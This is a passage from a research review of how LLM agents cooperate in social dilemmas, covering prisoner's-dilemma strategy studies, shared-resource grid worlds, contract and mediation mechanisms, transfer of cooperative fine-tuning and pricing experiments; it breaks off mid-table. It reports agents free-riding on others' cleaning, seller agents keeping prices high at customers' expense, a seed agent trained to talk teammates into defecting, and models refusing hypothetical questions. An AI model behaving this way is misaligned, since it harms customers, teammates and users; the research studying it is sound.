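An agent's owner might ask a model to write a complete strategy in advance instead of choosing each move. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, asked ChatGPT-4o to write strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 5 points. For each of three prompt styles, they requested 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, and had the model turn them into Python programs. The default style described the game, the "refine" style also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and the "prose" style presented the game as a story, such as a trade negotiation.

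The table gives the average points per round for a strategy of the first type when it meets one of the second.

| Prompt style | Aggressive meets aggressive | Cooperative meets aggressive | Aggressive meets cooperative | Cooperative meets cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.81 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 3.00 |
| Refine | 2.20 | 2.53 | 2.57 | 2.99 |
| Prose | 1.65 | 2.08 | 2.29 | 2.82 |

The aggressive strategies scored higher than their cooperative opponents but lower than a cooperative strategy would have in their place. A player that always defects against an unconditional cooperator gets 5 points a round, but the aggressive strategies got at most 2.57, so the "cooperative" strategies must have retaliated fairly often.

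With the refine and prose styles, an owner does better with a cooperative strategy whatever the others choose. With the default style, aggression is the best reply to aggression. If players meet at random, the payoffs for the default style imply that aggressive strategies do better once they make up more than about 78% of the population, so a population above that threshold would stay mostly aggressive.

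The neutral strategies played almost exactly like the cooperative ones. Willis and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning towards human values made the model prefer to cooperate. The longer version of the study, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), added Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For both models, the cooperative and neutral strategies did well in a tournament against human-written programs, while the aggressive ones did poorly.

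Later studies disagree about whether this advantage survives when successful strategies spread. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the cooperative bias persists in populations of 12 under a Moran process, in which strategies with higher payoffs are more likely to replace others. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in a public goods game, a common-pool resource game and a collective-risk game, in which a group that contributes too little may lose what it kept. Users in the simulation copied the agents of more successful users. Selfish strategies came to dominate large groups in all three games. In groups of four, competition between groups partly rescued cooperation in the first two games but not in the collective-risk game.

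In the study of 12-agent populations, either the selection method or the population size could explain the difference. The kind of game may matter too. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a strategy can retaliate against one defector, but players in the large groups could not because they were anonymous. The simulated users also switched agents purely on payoff, with no loyalty or switching costs, which probably makes selfishness spread faster than it would among real customers.

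### Who cleans the river?

In GovSim, a simulation built by Piatti and colleagues (2024), groups of language-model agents often used up a shared resource. The Concordia contest at NeurIPS 2024 tested how well agents' behaviour generalises across mixed-motive situations described in ordinary language. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in two grid worlds where agents must also work out hidden rules.

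Five agents share each world, and each is told in its prompt that only its own apples count. In OpenCleanup, apples grow only while a shared river is clean, and cleaning takes time that an agent could spend eating. In OpenHarvest, an empty tree regrows its apple only while there are other apples nearby, so a patch stops producing once the agents strip it bare. The agents can't talk, and each sees only a small area around itself. They play five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map and keep notes between trials.

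When all five agents ran on the same model, cleaning became concentrated in fewer agents over the trials for nearly every model. This can be a sensible division of labour. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B cleaned nearly as much in the last trial as in the second and maintained their scores. The GPT-6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less, which suggests free-riding. In the second trial of one GPT-6 Luna team, one agent cleared 49 cells of waste and ate nothing. Another noted afterwards that it had eaten 39 apples without going near the river, and planned to "rely on other agents' cleanup".

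Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one team. In OpenCleanup, the Claude Opus 5.5 agent did a growing share of the cleaning, while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped cleaning. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. But the Claude agent scored far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

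In OpenHarvest, the Claude agent stopped leaving apples to regrow, writing in its notes that others ate them. The mixed team stripped the orchard as fast as the teams made up of the other models. Agents can punish a single rival by firing a beam that sends it back to its starting area and freezes it for 12 steps, but one agent noted that using the beam once or twice on the worst offender "did not stop it".

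A separate experiment helps to explain why one cooperator could keep the river clean but not save the orchard. Guo and colleagues varied how many GPT-6 Luna agents in a team were told to care about the group, and told the rest to care only about themselves. In OpenHarvest, the selfish agents earned more however many teammates cooperated. In OpenCleanup, a lone cooperator among four selfish agents earned more than a selfish agent did in a team where nobody had been told to cooperate, because apples grow only if someone cleans. Cleaning alone can therefore be worthwhile even for a selfish agent, whereas leaving apples on a tree mostly benefits the others.

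This also makes it hard to tell how generous the Claude agent was. It was told to maximise its own score, and it cleaned where cleaning could still raise that score and gave up restraint where restraint could not. The results come from three random maps per world and one mixed line-up, and none of these models had special training to cooperate in games.

### Changing the rules instead of the agents

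If one cooperator can't protect a shared orchard, developers could train more agents to cooperate or change the game so that selfish agents cooperate too. Tewolde argues for the second approach in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* because platform operators can't control how other people train or instruct their agents.

*CoopEval* tests four ways of changing the rules, which Tewolde and colleagues call mechanisms:

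- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, and each player sees the new partner's record. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** A player may delegate its move to a mediator, a published rule that plays for everyone who delegates. It might, for example, cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does.
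- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, each player proposes a design and the players vote on which one to use. The players were the six models from the single-round tests, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two, and they had the same selfish instructions. The researchers ran every possible match-up three times, for more than 50,000 decisions. In the repeated games, the prompt gave an 80% chance of another round, but the games lasted 15 rounds. The researchers weighted each round's score by the chance of that round taking place.

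The table uses the same scale, where 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation. Scores for single games are rescaled from the published payoffs. The last column gives the average after selection among the models.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
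| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The public goods game is the only one with more than two players, and it shows the largest gap between repetition and contracts. Repetition recovered 77% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma but only 33% in the public goods game, while contracts did about equally well in both. This fits the five-player example, where withholding contributions hurts the whole group but a payment can target the free-rider. Group size may not be the only reason, though, because GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game, before there was anything to punish.

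Mediation also did worse with three players. A mediator that cooperates only when everyone delegates defects if even one player does not, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not delegate consistently.

Reputation did worst, although in theory it can sustain cooperation as well as the others. A record of a defection doesn't show whether the player was exploiting a cooperator or punishing a defector. The fuller records include enough information to tell these apart, but the models cooperated even less when given them. Tewolde suggests that the extra history becomes clutter and that the models had no shared norm for interpreting it. The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record.

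Selection removed the most cooperative model when the rules were unchanged. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, it raised cooperation almost to the maximum, because models that failed to cooperate received lower payoffs and became rarer. This is good evidence that cooperating was advantageous under these rules, but the simulation included only the same six models, none of them trained to exploit a mechanism. Agents trained on payoffs have found weaknesses in partners that untrained agents missed.

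### How a contract makes cooperation the selfish choice

In the running prisoner's dilemma, suppose that both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2 points. The payoffs become:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Row player defects** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 1 point more than defecting whatever the other player does, so a purely selfish player cooperates even in a single round. Any payment above 1 point has this effect. If both players cooperate, neither pays the other.

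The same approach works for the group of five. A player gains 0.7 by keeping the unit, so any penalty above 0.7 makes contributing the better choice. With a penalty of 1 unit, split among the other four players, a lone free-rider gets 1.2 and the contributors get 1.45 each. Tewolde and colleagues prove the general case with a contract under which every other player pays each cooperator more than any player could gain by defecting. These payments cancel out when everyone cooperates.

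The models often wrote suitable contracts. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, and in the prisoner's dilemma 81% did. The trust game, in which the two players have different roles, was harder, and most models succeeded between 50% and 67% of the time.

### What a contract needs

A contract needs someone who can enforce it by taking the payment from a player who would now prefer to keep it. Otherwise, defecting remains the better move. The penalty also has to be something the players can transfer and value alike, which is true of points and money but not of everything people negotiate over.

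It also needs **observability**, because the payment depends on what each player did. If the enforcer detects only half of all free-riding in the five-player game, the expected penalty is half the stated one, so the stated penalty has to exceed 1.4 instead of 0.7. Wrongly fining contributors weakens the incentive further. In OpenCleanup, the simulator tracks who cleaned the river, but an agent sees only what happens nearby.

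The hardest requirement may be getting every player to take part. In *CoopEval*, a contract takes effect only if all players sign. If one of the five refuses and the others then keep their units, the refuser gets 1 instead of the 1.5 it would get by signing, so it has a reason to sign. If the others are unconditional cooperators, they contribute anyway, and the refuser gets 2.2 and is better off refusing. A platform can avoid this by admitting only agents that accept its contract, but nobody can do that for a resource open to all, such as the small code-hosting sites that competing web crawlers knocked offline.

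### When dispositions still matter

Changing the rules affected these six models more than most training results would suggest, but nobody has directly compared rule changes with training. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents that Piche and colleagues trained would score 0.98 on the *CoopEval* scale, compared with 0.77 for untrained models under repetition. But the trained agents played copies of themselves, while the *CoopEval* models faced a mixture of partners. Tewolde and colleagues leave tests with fine-tuned agents to future work, and Tewolde cautions that the ranking compares particular implementations and is not a final judgment of the mechanisms.

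An agent's disposition also affects which contract it signs. The average scores of the six models varied widely under the same rules:

| Mechanism | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Reputation | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
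| Reputation, fuller records | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Mediation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Contracts | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

Under contracts, a player can score above 1 by collecting payments on top of the gains from cooperation. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 units, less than it would have got if nobody had contributed, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's average is very uncertain, so a few bad deals may account for it. Still, an agent can lose points by agreeing to overly generous terms as well as by making overly generous moves.

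A contract doesn't guarantee cooperation either, because rejecting every contract and defecting is still an equilibrium. The players need to be somewhat willing to propose and sign contracts, and firm enough to withhold cooperation when someone refuses.

Agents can also use contracts to cooperate against outsiders. In the story behind the traveler's dilemma, the players are two sellers, and full cooperation means both charge the highest price. The 0.71 that agents achieved with contracts there measures how well the sellers kept prices up at their customers' expense. The customers are not players and don't sign the contract, so whether an agent refuses such a deal depends on its training and instructions.

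## Does cooperation learned in one game carry over to other games?

Whether an agent proposes a fair contract or refuses one that harms outsiders depends on the tendencies it brings to the negotiation. Developers can't train an agent on every game it will meet, so training on one game is useful only if the resulting behaviour persists when the payoffs, labels and story change.

### A learned value or a learned habit?

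In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent earns the same utilitarian reward whether it tries to raise the total payoff or simply always cooperates, so a researcher has to find a situation where the two would lead to different choices. Renaming the actions reveals whether an agent has memorised one word, but not whether it picks whichever option comes first. Changing the payoffs helps only if it changes which move is right.

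Besides the training game, Tennant and colleagues tested their agents on the stag hunt, chicken and two coordination games, Defective Coordination and Bach or Stravinsky. In Defective Coordination, the move labelled defection is better for both players. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If both make the move labelled cooperation, the first player gets 3 points and the second gets 2. If both make the other move, these scores are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets any points.

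The test opponent moved at random. The table below gives the two players' combined points for each outcome. The last two columns are averages, calculated from the payoffs, for an agent that always makes the same move against this opponent.

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
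| Stag hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

In the first four games, always cooperating is the best an agent can do for the pair. This is true even in chicken, because the agent can't predict whether a random opponent will swerve. Only Defective Coordination can show whether an agent cares about the pair's total payoff or cooperates out of habit.

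### What the trained agents did in the other games

Each trained model played ten episodes of five moves in each game, with the new labels "action3" and "action4". The utilitarian agent cooperated essentially every time, regardless of the payoffs or its opponent's last move. In Defective Coordination this earned the pair about 1 point a round, when always defecting would have earned 4. Only this game could have shown that the agent was pursuing the pair's total payoff, and its play there showed that it was not. Tennant and colleagues suggest that it learned a bias towards cooperation because mutual cooperation was always best in the game it trained on.

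They measured success by regret, the gap between the highest moral reward available in a game and the reward the agent received. All the trained agents had less utilitarian regret in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, and more in the other three games. Playing against a random opponent would produce much of this pattern. If regret is a share of the highest total in the table, an agent that always cooperates with a random opponent has a regret of 0.10 in chicken, 0.17 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.31 in the stag hunt and 0.50 in Bach or Stravinsky, and no agent could do better. The higher regret in the last two games is therefore poor evidence that the agents' values failed to transfer.

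In all five games, the agent trained on the rule penalty almost never defected against an opponent who had just cooperated. It mostly defected after a defection, although in training it had come to cooperate in general. So the behaviour that the reward determined carried over, but the behaviour it left open changed. This is better evidence of transfer than the utilitarian agent's behaviour, because this agent's choice depended on what its opponent had done. But it could also have followed the rule by copying the label its opponent last used, without understanding the payoffs.

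Even in Defective Coordination, where the rule can penalise the better move, an agent that copies a random opponent's last move would earn the pair 2.5 points a round, compared with 1 point for the agent rewarded for the pair's total.

Because a random opponent doesn't respond to the agent's moves, these tests can't show whether the agent would restore cooperation after it broke down or resist a player trying to exploit it. There is also no good baseline, since the untrained model often failed to answer with a valid label. Tennant and colleagues tried instructing the untrained model to follow a deontological or utilitarian morality, but it still failed to give valid labels, so they could not compare training with prompting.

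### Swapped labels and reordered tables

The agents behaved the same way with new labels as with the labels they were trained on. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the original labels, the agents trained on moral rewards looked worse and the selfish agent looked better. The agents had attached a fixed meaning to each label and did not work out its new meaning from the payoff table.

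The group also changed the order of the rows and columns in the payoff table, which leaves the game unchanged. Reversing either the rows or the columns made little difference. Reversing both made the selfish agents choose the cooperative label as often as they had previously chosen the other one, so they looked more cooperative than the morally trained agents. An agent that based its choices on the payoffs would have ignored these changes. The model may have relied on several cues at once (the order of the rows, the order of the columns and the numbers in the labels), so that reversing one was not enough to change its choice.

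Labels can also strongly affect models that have had no cooperative training. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models playing against copies of themselves and reports that the larger ones cooperated in nearly every round when the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, even after changes to the story and the size of the payoffs. Renaming the moves Circle and Square made play erratic in all four models. Each condition had only a handful of runs, but the effect is large enough that a transfer test using the words "cooperate" and "defect" provides little evidence about the effects of training.

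A developer can make a label habit less useful by varying the payoff tables in training, as Lu and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

### Prompts without payoffs

Tennant and colleagues also tested prompts that differed increasingly from the training prompt. When they described the payoffs in sentences instead of a table, the agents made much the same choices. They then removed the numbers, either by describing two flatmates and a dirty flat or by naming the prisoner's dilemma and asking the model to assume the usual payoffs. Choices became closer to random, though the selfish agent still leaned towards defection and the agents trained on the rule or the sum leaned towards cooperation.

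Three further prompts had no payoffs or story. The first only told the model to choose "action3" or "action4". The second added that it was playing a game with another agent, and the third also gave the other agent's previous move. Several models answered the first of these with something other than a label, such as a request for more information. When the prompt mentioned a game, most models chose one of the two labels more than 80% of the time.

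Neither label is cooperative in these prompts, because the choice has no consequences. The agent trained on the rule still mostly chose "action3", the cooperative label in the other tests. The selfish agent chose "action4" more often than chance when the other agent had last played "action3".

Tennant and colleagues offer two explanations. The trained values may spill over into anything described as a game, or the model may simply have learned to choose the lower number. Both explanations depend on the order of the labels, because the number was the only clue in the prompts that "action3" was the cooperative move.

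### Training on reasoning instead of moves

Training on written reasoning gives a model more to carry over to another game than training on move labels. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that cooperation fell in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game when agents could see more of the past. They suspected that some models cooperated reliably because they reasoned more about the future. To test this, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on reasoning from a public goods game, choosing examples that considered long-term consequences, regardless of the move each one ended with.

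Copies of the trained model then played one another with 80 rounds of history visible. Cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points in four games, three of which were not in the training data. It came close to 100% in the public goods game, the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. The cooperative move was option 0 in the training game but option 3 in the traveler's dilemma, where it meant naming the highest price. A model that had only learned to pick option 0 would have named the lowest price.

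This is stronger evidence of transfer than the choices of a two-billion-parameter model with two-token answers, but it doesn't establish what the model learned. Of the examples that passed the filter, 98% ended in cooperation, so learning to think ahead was almost the same as learning to cooperate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. All four games also reward mutual cooperation, and the partners were copies of the same model, so an unconditional cooperator would have produced the same results. Testing the model in a game like Defective Coordination, or with a partner that always defects, would help settle the question, because an agent that thinks ahead should stop cooperating in both cases.

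### One trained agent among four untrained teammates

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained agent could make its untrained teammates cooperate. They used the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each round, each team's members speak in turn and then vote on whether to play Black (cooperate) or Red (defect). If both teams play Black, each gains 3 points, and if both play Red, each loses 3. If only one plays Red, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Points are multiplied by three in round 5, by five in round 8 and by ten in round 10, so the two teams can earn at most 150 points between them over the ten rounds.

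The trained agent, called a seed, learned by imitation, not from a reward. Hsing and colleagues had a larger model, Kimi-K2, write arguments for cooperation in 10,000 games against nine opponent strategies, most of which defect without provocation. They told Kimi-K2 to maintain its principles "even if exploited". They kept only examples that chose cooperation and justified it by the common good, and discarded retaliatory reasoning. One part of their quality score measured how often the team cooperated immediately after the other team defected, so tit-for-tat would score zero on that part.

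They then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on the result. They chose this model because it did worst of the seven they compared. The training data came from five stories, including climate policy and vaccine sharing. The main tests used three others: an abstract version, a trade war, and a dispute between two engineering teams over computing resources.

The table shows how often the team cooperated. In the muted runs, the seeds could announce a recommendation but not argue for it. In the control runs, the same model had trained on general reasoning examples instead of cooperative ones.

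| Trained agents in the team | Seeds | Muted seeds | Control agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.8% | – | 25% |
| 1 | 62.2% | 38% | 41% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% | 35% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% | 29% |

One seed more than doubled cooperation, a gain of 37 points. Comparison with the control agents shows that fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the full increase. But one control agent raised cooperation by 16 points, so noise or some general effect of fine-tuning may account for part of the gain.

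The effect also depended on the story. In a separate comparison, one seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in the dispute over computing resources but only from 32% to 36% in the trade war, where the prompt includes a warning to advisers not to be "the sucker at this table". The same prompt defines the goal as the combined welfare of both nations, so the seed was arguing for something its teammates had already been told to pursue. Agents with purely selfish instructions would probably be harder to persuade.

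### Did the arguments make the difference?

Muting one seed removed about two thirds of the gain. Hsing and colleagues conclude that cooperation spread through the seed's arguments rather than its presence or vote. After teammates heard one unmuted seed, 61 of their votes moved towards cooperation and 28 moved away from it.

The results for three and four muted seeds are harder to explain. Three seeds are a majority in a team of five, so if they had all voted for Black, their team would have cooperated in every round, but the reported rate is only 50%. The seeds may often have voted for Red once they could no longer write out an argument. Muting would then have changed the seeds' own behaviour as well as their influence on others.

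The rate could also be an average over both teams. If the seeded team always cooperated and the other always defected, the average would be exactly 50% and the teams' combined score exactly 0, which is what Hsing and colleagues report for these runs. In that case, muting the seeds would not have reduced their team's cooperation. The test is therefore suggestive, but it doesn't clearly separate persuasion from voting.

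### After the seeds left

In another test, Hsing and colleagues waited until a team was cooperating steadily and then replaced its seeds with untrained agents. Cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3% in teams that had one seed and from 100% to 82.5% in teams that had three, but it stayed well above the 24.8% in teams that never had a seed.

The new agents could still see the results of earlier rounds, though not the discussions. This record of successful cooperation may have been enough to keep them cooperating, whether or not anyone had accepted the seeds' reasons. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge this and say a fresh game would be needed to separate the two explanations.

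Cooperation persisted almost completely in the pandemic and AI-safety stories but fell much more in the abstract game and the election story. Part of the persistence may come from how the untrained model already responds to each story. When the group was choosing its models, untrained Qwen3-14B earned a combined score of 138 out of 150 in the pandemic story, although the prompt in that comparison may have encouraged cooperation. It scored −42 in the AI-safety story, so the persistence there is better evidence that the seeds had a lasting effect.

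### From team votes to trading sugar and spice

Hsing and colleagues tested their model without further training in Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents live on a grid and need both sugar and spice to survive. Half the agents use up sugar faster and the other half use up spice faster, so they have a reason to trade. When two agents meet, they talk, negotiate a trade and then decide separately whether to hand over what they promised.

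One population contained only trained agents and the other only untrained ones. A prompt gave the agents in both populations a selfish, exploitative character.

| Measure | Trained agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings that ended in a completed trade | 91.5% | 21.6% |
| Agents that avoided starvation | 85% | 13% |
| Average lifespan, in time steps | 72.4 | 44.3 |
| Average wealth at death | 144.6 | 47.5 |

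Sugarscape has different rules, allows private conversations and has no team vote, so the trained model must have learned more than to vote for Black. But trade in Sugarscape benefits both sides, and even a selfish agent has to trade to survive. The trained agents may have been better at recognising this, or at completing a deal, without caring more about their partners.

Hsing and colleagues also tracked each agent's moral leaning on a scale from −1 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. The trained and untrained populations both started at −0.8, and the trained agents moved towards altruism by 0.046, compared with 0.002 for the untrained ones. They see this as a sign that training gave agents a disposition that changes their beliefs, but the trained agents still ended at about −0.75.

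### A disposition or a skill at persuasion?

In Sugarscape, the trained agents cooperated with each other in private, which suggests that they learned a disposition to cooperate. In the Red-Black Game, most of the effect came from changing other agents' votes, which is evidence that they learned to persuade. They could have learned both, since the training data contained cooperative choices and arguments for them.

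Hsing and colleagues ran another Sugarscape experiment that helps separate the two. They mixed trained agents, which also had an altruistic prompt, with untrained agents that had a neutral one. The table shows the share of meetings that ended in a trade.

| Share of trained altruists | Altruist meets neutral | Neutral meets neutral | Neutral meets neutral, steps 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 34.8% | 17.9% |
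| 20% | 82.9% | 34.5% | 9.7% |
| 40% | 78.4% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 76.1% | 38.2% | 55.3% |

The trained agents traded successfully with neutral ones, but the neutral agents traded no better among themselves until trained altruists made up half of the population. The trained agents also had an altruistic prompt, so the experiment cannot show how much of their cooperation came from training.

Seeds can also learn to persuade others to defect. A single agent trained on arguments for defection lowered cooperation in a team of untrained Llama models from 62% to 13%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much more capable model, had more influence than the cooperative seed when its prompt told it to cooperate, but less when it didn't.

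In a public goods game without a team vote, four seeds raised the average contribution of untrained agents by about a quarter, from 58.5 to 73.4. The effect was smaller than in the team game, but it shows that the seeds' influence did not depend entirely on majority voting.

### Could other agents exploit the seeds?

The training data encouraged the seed agents to keep cooperating after a defection. Piche and colleagues trained their agents to reciprocate, so those agents defect against defectors. A seed agent that learned to keep cooperating would instead continue to argue for cooperation, and if its teammates agreed, the whole team would be exposed to exploitation.

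Against an opponent that always plays Red, a team loses 3 more points by cooperating than by defecting in an ordinary round, and 30 more in the last. Over the full game, a team that always cooperates scores −150 and its opponent scores +150, while a team that always defects scores −75, as does its opponent. If cooperative rounds were spread evenly, raising cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2% would lower the team's score by about 28 points.

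It is unclear whether the headline increase to 62.2% reflects a team reaching mutual cooperation or being exploited more often. In a caption, Hsing and colleagues state that their main experiments used an opponent that always defects. Yet they describe the teams' combined score as turning "non-positive" when the seeds were muted, although it could never have been positive against such an opponent.

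The Sugarscape results don't answer this either. The measure of success counts every completed trade, so an agent that accepts terrible terms scores the same as one that bargains well. In the main comparison, the trained agents met only each other. Hsing and colleagues say they don't know whether their seeds' arguments would hold up against agents that deliberately deceive them.

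## Does cooperative game training change how a model behaves as an assistant?

A model trained on cooperative games will usually also answer questions, draft letters and negotiate for its user, so the training could improve or worsen that work.

One reason to expect a change is that fine-tuning adjusts parameters the model uses for everything it writes. If the easiest way to fit the training examples is a general change, such as giving more weight to the other side's wishes, that change will appear in other tasks too. Narrow fine-tuning sometimes shifts a model's behaviour this broadly. In tests by Tennant and colleagues, the agent trained on the rule penalty still preferred the cooperative label when the prompt contained no payoffs.

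But that agent may only have learned which label to print when a prompt looks like its training prompt. A request to proofread a letter looks nothing like a payoff table, so the habit might never appear there. Only tests outside games can tell these explanations apart, and few researchers have run them. *Pedagogical Games* reports fewer harmful actions in such tests, but only after one kind of training game.

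### GPT-4o after 400 prisoner's dilemmas

Lu and colleagues tested their two fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on driverless cars, pricing and safety benchmarks. Both had trained on a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The self-interested agent had learned to maximise its own points, and the Kantian agent had learned to choose as *homo moralis* would. Every answer in the training examples was three digits, each 0 or 1.

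The table shows how often each player cooperated, averaged over six payoff tables.

| Player | Moving first | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, told to be purely self-interested | 66% | 100% | 34% |
| Self-interested agent | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Kantian agent | 98% | 89% | 6% |

Fine-tuning stopped the self-interested agent from cooperating after the other player cooperated. Instructing the untrained model to be selfish did not have this effect, and it made the model cooperate more often after a defection. The untrained model was very sensitive to wording. When Lu and colleagues gave it the instructions that the human participants read, it cooperated after a defection 95% of the time instead of 2%.

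The self-interested agent did not become consistently selfish, however. It always cooperated when moving first, even where its own guesses about the other player favored defecting. In the first payoff table, defecting would earn about 50 points under those guesses, compared with 28 for cooperating. Lu and colleagues suggest that their method of selecting examples left too many in which cooperating first was the best move.

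The agent's self-interest also did not carry over to the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. Accepting the worst offer earned 15 points and rejecting it earned 10, but the self-interested agent rejected it every time. It acted less selfishly than the untrained model, which accepted the offer in 54% of runs. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model with no such fine-tuning, always accepted.

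### Which car would the agent buy?

For their first test outside games, Lu and colleagues reused a 2016 study of attitudes to driverless cars, in which a car must either swerve and kill its passengers or stay on course and kill a larger number of pedestrians. The models often refused to answer until the researchers added a prompt explaining that the experiment was hypothetical.

With one passenger and ten pedestrians, both agents and the untrained model called swerving the moral choice in every run. About three quarters of people gave the same answer. In a second scenario, the agent was in the car with either a family member or a coworker, facing 20 pedestrians. It rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to buy a car that saves the most lives, and how likely it was to buy one that protects its passengers.

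| | Life-saving car, family | Life-saving car, coworker | Protective car, family | Protective car, coworker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | 37 | 46 | 41 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 66 | 71 | 14 | 21 |
| Self-interested agent | 20 | 88 | 0 | 1 |
| Kantian agent | 66 | 67 | 7 | 2 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the self-interested agent responds to its personal stakes, while the Kantian agent treats everyone alike. A self-interested passenger should want the protective car, but this agent rated it 0 in all 200 runs involving a family member. Its average rating of 20 for the life-saving car is also misleading, because the published spread matches 40 answers of 100 and 160 answers of 0. The agent therefore treated the scale as a yes-or-no question.

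That may have carried over from training, where every digit of an answer was 0 or 1. But the Kantian agent was trained on the same format and still used the middle of the scale. Its answers about the life-saving car were close to the untrained model's, so they are weak evidence that it had acquired new values.

### Two sellers and their customers

The pricing test was closer to ordinary assistant work. The system prompt read "You are a helpful AI pricing assistant", and the user wanted prices that would maximise long-run profit. Two agents sold similar products for 300 rounds, each with a unit cost of 1. Each saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and profits and kept notes for later rounds. If both sellers charge *p*, the share of customers who buy from each is

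e^(8 − 4p) / (1 + 2e^(8 − 4p))

In a single round, the Nash equilibrium price is 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.93.

Lu and colleagues used two prompts. One, which they call collusive, warned against actions that undermine profitability but didn't tell the agents to coordinate. The other encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually means selling more. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs.

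| Pair of agents | Profit-protecting prompt | Exploratory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained GPT-4o agents | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two self-interested agents | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two Kantian agents | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Both kinds of fine-tuning lowered prices, and the Kantian agents charged the least. With the exploratory prompt, they charged less than the competitive price. But changing the prompt moved prices by 0.20 to 0.31, at least as much as any difference between pairs under the same prompt.

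When a Kantian agent met a self-interested one under the profit-protecting prompt, both charged between 1.65 and 1.69. Lu and colleagues observed that the Kantian agent tended to settle on a price and keep it, which let its competitor keep its own price high. Under the exploratory prompt, the Kantian agent charged 1.49 against the self-interested agent and 1.44 against a copy of itself. An agent's effect on customers therefore depends on the other seller as well as on its own cooperative training.

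### When cooperation harms people outside the game

Sellers engage in tacit collusion when they keep prices high without an explicit agreement. For the sellers, this is cooperation in a social dilemma, since each could gain by undercutting the other but both would earn less if both did so. Customers pay higher prices as a result. The next table is calculated from the demand formula, assuming both sellers charge the stated price in every round. Customer surplus is the difference between what the products are worth to buyers and what they pay.

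| Situation | Price | Sellers' joint profit | Customer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 1.47 | 44.6 | 71.5 |
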